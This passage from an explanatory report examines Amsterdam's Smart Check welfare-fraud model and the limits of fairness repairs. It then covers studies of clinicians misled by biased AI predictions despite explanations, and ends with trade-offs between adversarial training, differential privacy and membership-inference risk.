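An honest member of group A is almost four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest member of group B, even though the model's flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups and it catches the same share of errors in each.

The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which uses it to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from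 Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally precise rating had to produce unequal errors of some kind.

Strictly, the conflict is among precision, the false-positive rate and the miss rate. The first two can be equal across groups if the third is not. In the example, the city could lower group A's false-positive rate to 4% and keep precision at 0.6, but only if the model found 47 instead of 180 of the 300 people in group A who need investigating. It would then miss 84% of them, compared with 40% in group B, a difference that group B could fairly complain about.

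There are two exceptions. If the true rates are equal, all the measures can be equal too. And a perfect model, with a precision of 1 and no misses, has a false-positive rate of zero in every group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that these are also the only exceptions for risk scores. They set three conditions: a score of 0.3 must mean a 30% chance in every group, and likewise for other scores; people who have the property in question must have the same average score in every group; and so must people who lack it. They also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of the exceptions. The proof does not depend on who or what produces the scores, so it applies to Amsterdam's caseworkers as much as to Smart Check.

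The proofs rule out a model with no gaps at all, but a more accurate model can narrow one gap without widening the others. If precision in the example rose to 0.9 and the miss rate fell to 0.1 in both groups, the false-positive rates would be about 4% and 1%. The gap would shrink from 13 percentage points to 3, and precision would still be equal. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes further than the proofs do when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole in which less bias on one measure always means more on another.

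### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

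The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed a different bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To repair the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. Suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases in the training data are labelled investigation-worthy. A common formula gives each Western investigation-worthy case a weight of 1.25 (50/40) and each non-Western one a weight of 0.83 (50/60), so both groups count as if they had 50 such cases. Nationality was never an input to the model, but after this change, using other data as a proxy for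 it could no longer improve the model's predictions much in training.

The reweighting almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the chosen measure. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that difference also grew after the reweighting. The city had not noticed because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

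Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He wrote that a model that treats migrants fairly on average can still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases are hard to detect. Each further division also leaves fewer people in each group.

Weerts objects more generally that repairs which simply close the gap in error rates treat different causes alike, although these call for different remedies. The model may predict less well for one group, the true rates may differ between groups, or past staff may have labelled people wrongly. If the labels are wrong, nobody can tell from the data which ones, so equal error rates may still send investigators to the wrong people.

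### The live pilot

In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city wrote in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. Satisfied with these results, the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

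| Test | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had returned in the opposite direction. The model also failed at its main task of reducing investigations. It led to more of them, and its flags were correct about as often as the caseworkers' had been.

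The sources disagree about how closely the pilot compared the model with people. The Pulitzer Center article says a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old procedure, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. The register entry may reconcile these accounts, since it says enforcement staff checked the applications that the model flagged. Such a check can show that a flag was wrong, but not whom a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

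Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others on the team wanted to test the model for about another year. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot instead and later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city's register entry, last edited in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims that Smart Check is fairer than staff and better at selecting cases.

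### Why the repaired model failed

The impossibility proofs explain little of this, because they concern equalising several measures at once and the city was trying to equalise only one, which no theorem rules out. They explain why the city had to choose a measure and why a gap in precision could remain, but not why the bias changed direction or why investigations increased.

The difference between the training cases and ordinary applications is a more likely cause of the increase. Suppose a model flags 60% of the people who need investigating and 30% of the rest. If half of all cases need investigating, as in the training data, two-thirds of its flags are correct. If only 7% do, about one in eight of the same model's flags is correct (0.042/0.321 ≈ 0.13). Smart Check's share of correct flags did not fall that far, but Lighthouse Reports concluded that its threshold of 0.56 was too low for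 the people it was used on. The city could easily have corrected this by raising the threshold.

A higher threshold would not by itself have explained or removed the new bias, some of which may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 36 of the men and 44 of the women, it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. A model equally likely to wrongly flag either sex would produce a gap at least that large about 4 times in 10. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 180 men and 220 women, the gap would still be 22%, but chance alone would produce one at least that large only about 2 times in 100. A percentage is weak evidence of either bias or fairness without the number of people behind it. If the team tried several ways of weighting the data and kept the one that gave the smallest gap, part of that success was probably luck, and some of the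 gap would normally reappear with new applicants.

Unreliable labels may also have contributed, because the city's own investigators decided whether a flag was wrong. In the pilot, the model disproportionately flagged Dutch nationals and women by mistake, as caseworkers had. Investigators may have cleared these two groups more readily in both cases, so part of the measured bias may have come from their verdicts. The city could check this by having a second investigator judge the same files without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality.

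The best remedy for biased labels is to investigate some people at random, because the results then do not depend on whom staff found suspicious. But the data professionals whom Weerts interviewed said that inspectors dislike checking people who are almost certainly following the rules, and that the sample has to be very large when violations are rare. At a fraud rate of 3%, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases, too few to compare many groups. Privacy law also limits the use of data on origin for such comparisons.

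There is good evidence that a shift between training and use led to the extra investigations, but the cause of the bias reversal has not been established. Lighthouse Reports also found the reversal hard to explain, and more months of testing might have helped to distinguish chance from other explanations.

### Should the city have built it at all?

De Zwart thinks that no amount of testing could have saved Smart Check. He says the city used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still pursued a fundamentally bad idea, because past data cannot justify suspicion of a particular person, however fair or accurate the model is. He would rather see an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said the risk of a discriminatory computer system was one of the reasons the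 council opposed the pilot.

The opposite view is that the testing succeeded. The city made its model public, tried it on a limited number of applications, found that it did not work and stopped before it could affect many more people. Organisations rarely let outsiders document such a failure in this detail. But the city stopped late in the process. Tests before the pilot had wrongly suggested that the model was fair, and its unfairness became clear only when the city used it on real applicants, some of whom faced needless investigations.

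Stopping also meant going back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers this the uncomfortable part of the decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. Van der Vliet answers that the council had always called the existing system discriminatory too. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the city conceded that it could not prevent bias in its staff's decisions. It planned to add random checks to the usual ones to measure that bias.

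Much of the disagreement depends on what each side compares Smart Check with. A model has an advantage over biased caseworkers because the city can measure and adjust it, but only if it also performs better, which Smart Check did not. The case for a model is much weaker when the alternative is a welfare office that investigates fewer people. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, published by the university where she works, Weerts partly agreed with Amnesty International that the Dutch government might do better to stop using such systems. She still thought that they could work in some cases if developers did everything right, but that is expensive, and she suggested that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud.

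Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, similarly argued that the money spent on Smart Check could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. She also thought the many protocols had obscured questions that politicians should have settled beforehand, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias.

### What benefit recipients think

De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check, because its members felt too much emotion about the benefit system. Surveys in the United States and Britain suggest that other people share the council's distrust. Mengchen Dong of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and their colleagues ran three surveys with more than 3,200 people, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). Participants chose between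 waiting longer for a human official's decision, for example eight weeks, and getting a faster decision from an AI system with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting a claim.

Many people accepted somewhat more errors in return for a faster decision, but benefit recipients were clearly more reluctant than others. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. In Britain, the researchers recruited equal numbers of people with and without Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households, to compare the two groups properly. Many British participants preferred a human official even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. Telling people they could appeal to a human raised their trust only slightly.

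The researchers also asked each group to guess what the other would choose. People without benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Recipients guessed the other group's choices more accurately. An average over the whole population would therefore hide the objections of the people a welfare system affects most, and officials who try to imagine those objections are likely to underestimate them.

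The survey choices were hypothetical, and no participant answered as an applicant in Amsterdam. Participants also judged a system that decides claims, whereas Smart Check only selected applications for people to investigate, so recipients might object to it less. But the surveys offered a faster decision in return. Smart Check offered individual applicants only the hope of fewer needless investigations, and the number of investigations rose in the pilot.

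## Clinicians, biased predictions and the limits of explanations

Amsterdam's staff could read every curve in Smart Check, but the model still treated groups unequally. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has called on developers to make the logic of their models transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The hope is that a doctor who sees why a model suggests pneumonia will notice when the reason is bad. Engineers have found dangerous faults by reading a model, but in experiments, clinicians who see an explanation next to a wrong prediction have been much less successful at spotting the problem.

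### The model that learned asthma was protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. A less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

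Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern in the records was real. Doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML*, a set of lecture slides, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

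Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home, but only 5% die in intensive care, where doctors routinely send them. Among other patients, 10% die under ordinary care. A model that fits the hospital's records perfectly will rate asthmatics as low-risk, and if the hospital follows the model and sends them home, 20% of them will die. The model estimates the risk of death under the care that doctors used to give, but the hospital needs to know the risk without that care, which the records of asthmatics in intensive care cannot show.

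Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the false rule also predicts deaths well in those records. The rule is a fault only in some uses. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says such a model is good for health insurers, who want to predict what usually happens to patients, but needs repair before anyone bases treatment on it.

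The researchers in the 1990s knew how to correct a neural network's error about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other errors the networks contained. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted risk factors. It had learned the same false rule about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

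Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model of the same family as Smart Check on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model learned the asthma rule again, and it also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk than others, which researchers on the earlier project had not noticed. The old neural network had probably learned similar rules about chest pain and heart disease, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract.

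Finding such a fault is easier than correcting it. An expert can delete the asthma term, but the model then treats asthma as harmless. The expert can instead change the term so that asthma raises the risk, but must decide by how much without an answer in the data. Other variables, such as wheezing, may still carry part of the pattern. The expert must also recognise a false rule on sight. Any doctor would question the idea that asthma protects people, but a false rule about sodium levels might seem plausible.

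### The Michigan experiment

The experts who read the pneumonia model had time to examine all of it, but a clinician on a ward sees one prediction about one patient. In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help in that situation. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

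In an online survey, the clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause, and they recommended treatment. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two of the nine cases came without AI and served as a baseline, the next six came with AI predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

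Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured layer over the X-ray that marks the areas the model relied on. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80.

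| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | Baseline (68.3% to 77.8%) |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Among clinicians shown biased predictions, those who also saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. The experiment therefore did not establish whether heatmaps protect against biased predictions. The interval includes no benefit, but also a benefit of 7 points, which would undo more than half of the damage. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the whole field, cites the 9.1-point loss among clinicians who saw heatmaps in a passage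 on the harm that transparency can do. It omits the larger loss among clinicians who saw no heatmap, although the biased predictions caused the harm in both groups.

Taken at face value, the figures also show how a harmful system can look good on average. When clinicians saw heatmaps, their accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and fell 9.1 with the biased ones. Their overall accuracy would be higher than without AI as long as fewer than about a third of the predictions were biased (4.4/13.5 ≈ 0.33). But if the model is biased against very old patients, the loss falls on them consistently.

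Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obviously misplaced heatmaps. Many may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports in *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Heatmaps also show which parts of an image a model uses but not how it uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), illustrates this with two essentially identical heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". A clinician who sees colour over a patient's bones may therefore think only that the heatmap is imprecise.

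The participants were younger than the average clinician, and no real patient depended on their answers. On a ward, they might be more careful, or they might be more inclined to accept the prediction because they are short of time. The second is more likely, according to an editorial published with the study.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines over-reliance, also called automation bias, as accepting an AI system's wrong output or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. Experience offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study of 27 radiologists who believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, though the researchers had made the suggestions up. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from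 80% to 20%, and the share for very experienced readers from 82% to 46%.

If people cannot recognise wrong predictions, a system could hide the ones it is unsure of. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who again diagnosed patients with respiratory failure and chose treatments for them. After three cases without AI, one group saw all the model's predictions. The other group saw a message in place of each wrong prediction, which stated that the model left the decision to them. These results cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld:

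| Measure | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped clinicians from giving unnecessary treatments but not from missing necessary ones. They may have taken the absence of a heart failure prediction as a sign that the patient did not have heart failure, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Undertreatment may also be more harmful than overtreatment in respiratory failure. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which ones were wrong.

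Jabbour and colleagues found that people do not decide as usual when the AI gives no answer. This matters for assurance because developers often assume otherwise and test such a system only in simulation.

### When the explanation is in words

Language models can give written reasons, which a doctor can check against medical knowledge. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Those who received a list of five possible diagnoses,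 each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than those who worked alone.

The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists correct the model's mistakes, but their data support this only weakly. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer, so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. When the formats were equally correct, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this comparison left out the cases where advice could make the most difference. When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 31% with the plain answer and 80% with the list of five.

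References to medical sources can mislead in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and judged whether each passage supported the model's answer. They could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 correct ones.

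In 48 of these decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in the passages kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who saw support did so in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the comparison was not randomized. Physicians already persuaded by the model may have been more likely to see support in a passage. Still, physicians have good reason to trust a supported answer, because the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found at least one supporting passage and on 66% of the others.

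Written explanations did help people find an AI's errors in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study that used questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants who saw only the AI's answer recovered from 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw a language model's explanation recovered from 47.5%, still less than half. Explanations may have worked better here than with chest X-rays because a test question, unlike an X-ray, contains everything the reader needs to check the argument.

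The wider medical literature rarely tests for this danger. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it directly and increased trust in 24 of 33. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made the problem worse, and two had mixed or null results. In both studies where explanations helped, they were designed for this purpose, for example by setting contrasting arguments side by side. More trust is a benefit only if the prediction is correct, so the trust figures are not evidence of safety.

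Clinicians may benefit more from a warning that AI advice could be wrong than from an explanation of the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light provides a second opinion rather than an explanation, so it is useful only as long as the other models do not make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

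### Three purposes of interpretability

The pneumonia model and the Michigan experiment involved different tests, although their results seem to conflict on whether interpretability makes a system safer. Engineers, users and the people affected by a decision want to know different things about a system, so evidence that an explanation helps one group is little evidence that it helps the others. The tests in this table are suggestions.

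| Purpose | What the person wants to know | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer finds a fault | Has the model learned something false or harmful? | Plant known faults and count how many engineers find |
| A user judges one output | Should I accept this prediction for this patient? | Show users right and wrong predictions, with and without explanations, and compare their decisions |
| An affected person contests a decision | Which fact or rule counted against me, and was it wrong? | Put errors into case files and count how many people get the decision corrected |

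A heatmap can help an engineer without helping a user. An engineer who looks at 500 X-rays and sees colour over the bones in most of them will suspect a fault, whereas a clinician sees the colour on one X-ray while treating a patient. Even for engineers, the pneumonia model shows only that examining a model can reveal a serious fault. It doesn't show how many faults they miss, because nobody knew in advance how many there were.

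During normal work, a hospital can collect evidence of how an AI affects clinicians' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. The hospital can then count how often clinicians changed a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they corrected a wrong one. This requires clinicians to make their first decision before they see the AI's result.

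People who want to contest a decision need accurate reasons for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, an American reoffending score that uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants have at least one error in their file (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73). Defendants can correct an error only if they know which entries the score uses. An explanation based on a simpler model that imitates the score could mislead them. Such a model might reproduce most COMPAS scores by using race, even if COMPAS itself uses only age and criminal record, and defendants would then challenge a rule that COMPAS does not use. Even with accurate reasons, they cannot get a decision changed unless an official has the power to change it, which is a matter of governability.

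### Readable models or explained opaque ones

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build a readable model instead of building an opaque one and a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, nobody would need the opaque model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell when. The developer also has two models to check for faults instead of one.

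This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. A developer can also explain a single decision by changing one input and running the opaque model again. If a bank's model refuses a loan at an income of €30,000 and grants it at €32,000 with everything else unchanged, that is an exact fact about the model that the applicant can use. But it does not show whether the model's decisions about other applicants are sensible, so an engineer looking for hidden faults would still prefer a readable model.

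Another objection is that medicine relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because it had proved effective. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly favours methods that verify a system over methods that explain it. But verification has to test the right thing, and the pneumonia models passed their tests on old records despite containing the asthma rule. A clinical trial could have exposed the rule, but possibly only after some asthmatics had died after being sent home. Reading the model revealed the danger before any patient was at risk.

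The dispute also depends on how much accuracy developers lose by using a readable model. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth. Caruana and colleagues began from the common view that developers often have to choose between the two, but their results support Rudin, at least for hospital records. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died (or returned to hospital within 30 days) than for a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

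| Method | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| One curve per data point | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Curves plus pairs of data points | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted decision trees) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The best readable model came first on one task and practically tied for first on the other. The simplest readable model scored about 0.03 lower on hospital returns, so how much performance is lost depends on which readable model a developer chooses. Readability is also a matter of degree. The model for hospital returns had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers explained it by showing the few that mattered most for each patient. No doctor could check all of them the way a team might check the 56 terms of the pneumonia model.

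Rudin expects little loss of accuracy when the data consist of meaningful entries such as age, blood pressure or past convictions. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the method would have.

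Readable models are harder to build for images and language. A pixel means nothing by itself, so an image has no short list of entries for a readable model to add up. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large lead in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some readability into such models without losing accuracy. No readable model yet comes close to a large language model at answering free-form medical questions. A hospital that predicts deaths from patient records can therefore reasonably ask a supplier to show that an opaque model beats a good readable one. If it wants a system that reads X-rays or answers doctors' questions, it will usually have to accept an opaque model and test how its own clinicians respond when the model is wrong.

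## Laboratory tests of how one protection weakens another

A supplier can also make a model safer by changing how it trains the model or what it releases with each prediction. Developers usually test such a protection only against the risk it targets. But a hospital that buys a model hardened against tampered images also needs to know whether the hardening has made its patients' records easier to extract. Researchers test for this in laboratories by attacking the same kind of model with and without the protection.

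### Adversarial training

An attacker can make a model misread an image by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training uses such altered images as training examples. For each image, the software searches for the alteration that increases the model's error the most, within a fixed limit on its size. It then adjusts the model to reduce the error on the altered image, and it repeats both steps many times over the whole dataset. The aim is to find the model settings θ that solve

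min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of [max over ‖a‖ ≤ r of loss(f_θ(x + a), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, a is the alteration and r is the limit on the alteration's size. The loss measures how wrong the model's output f_θ(x + a) is. The maximum is the loss under the worst alteration within that limit, and training looks for the model that makes this loss as small as possible.

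In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this on a standard set of small photographs. Their unprotected model classified 83% of normal photographs correctly.

| Limit r | Unprotected model, altered photographs | Protected model, altered photographs | Protected model, normal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24% | 67% | 81% |
| 0.03 | 9% | 39% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 27% | 66% |

With the smallest limit, the protection raised accuracy under attack by 43 percentage points and lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 2. With a limit of 0.05, the gain was 19 points and the loss was 17. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy in ordinary use, by an amount that depends on how strong an attack the developer prepares for.

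### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change the result of a computation. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and that M is a training procedure with some randomness in it. M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget is stricter. δ is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 means any result is at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. If a model trained without Anna's record would lead an insurer to raise her premium with a probability of 1%, including her record would make that probability at most about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee alone offers little protection. Even a small ε does not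 stop a model from learning that smokers fall ill more often, which may raise the premiums of smokers whose records were never in the data.

The standard algorithm for private training adds two steps to ordinary training. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each record, which is the direction and size of the change to the model's settings that would reduce the error on that record, and then applies the average. Private training first clips each gradient to a maximum size, which limits how much any one record can contribute. Before updating the model, it also adds random noise in proportion to that maximum to hide the contribution that remains.

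With a limit of 1, clipping leaves a gradient of size 1 unchanged but shrinks one of size 5 to 1. Large gradients come from records that the model still gets wrong, and these often belong to rare groups. Suppose a batch contains 95 common records with gradients of size 1 and 5 rare ones with gradients of size 5. Without clipping, the rare records contribute 21% of the total gradient size (25 of 120). With clipping, they contribute 5% (5 of 100), and the noise makes this weaker signal even harder to learn. Protecting privacy can thus harm equity. In *SoK*, a survey of such side effects, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) report that private training widens the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and that the gap grows as ε shrinks.

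### Finding out who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. That fact alone can be harmful, for example if everyone in the data had the same disease. In one version, the attacker trains some imitation models with the record and others without it, then checks which group responds to the record more like the real model does. The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on.

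Such an attack can have low average accuracy and still expose some people. In an earlier experiment that Waheed and colleagues cite, the attacker was right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But at a cautious setting, the attack identified 8.4% of the members while wrongly naming 0.1% of the non-members. If half of the candidates are members, about 99% of the people it names at this setting are members. Differential privacy with ε = 1 would limit any such attack to identifying about 0.27% of the members at the same false-alarm rate (2.7 × 0.1%).

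Adversarial training can make it easier to infer whether a record was in the training data. The model has to give the right answer for every slightly altered version of a training image, so each image has more influence on the model. According to Duddu and colleagues, the model's responses to training records then differ more from its responses to other records, and the attacker looks for that difference. More training data reduce the effect, while a larger model increases it.

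Explanations, which protect people by helping them notice a model's faults, can also give away training data. Some are heatmaps like those in the Michigan experiment. Others list the training records that influenced the output most, or give the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. All of them give an attacker extra information. If a hospital's system justifies a diagnosis by showing the past patients who influenced it most, it hands over part of its training data with each answer. Duddu and colleagues report that such explanations can allow perfect reconstruction of training records, especially unusual ones. Their survey also covers many other side effects, both harmful and helpful:

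| Protection | Can make worse | Can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, gaps in accuracy between classes | Defence against false claims that a model is stolen |
| Removing unusual training records | Membership inference, unequal treatment of minorities | Defence against altered inputs |
| Differential privacy | Defence against altered inputs (disputed), gaps in accuracy between groups | Secrecy of sensitive traits such as race |
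| Training for equal treatment of groups | Membership inference, defence against altered inputs and against tampering with training data | Secrecy of sensitive traits |
| Explanations | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, theft of the model | Detection of unfair treatment |

Unusual records are the most exposed to membership inference. Surprisingly, when a developer removes them and retrains the model, it memorises other records instead, which then become more exposed than before.

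### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues conjecture that most of these effects have two underlying causes. A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data. It memorises a record when it gets that record right only because the record was in the training data. They measure the memorisation of one record as

mem = Pr(correct answer, trained with the record) − Pr(correct answer, trained without it)

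For example, if a model classifies an unusual patient correctly 95% of the time when her record is in the training data and 15% of the time when it is missing, her memorisation score is 0.8. A model can memorise a few such patients and still do well on new ones, so memorisation can occur without overfitting.

To predict a side effect, researchers look for a factor that links a protection to a risk. Adversarial training increases the difference between a model's responses to training records and to other records. Membership inference works better when this difference is large, so adversarial training should increase the risk of membership inference. Differential privacy reduces this difference, so it should lower the risk. The survey tracks about ten such factors, including the size of the dataset, the size of the model and the number of rare records.

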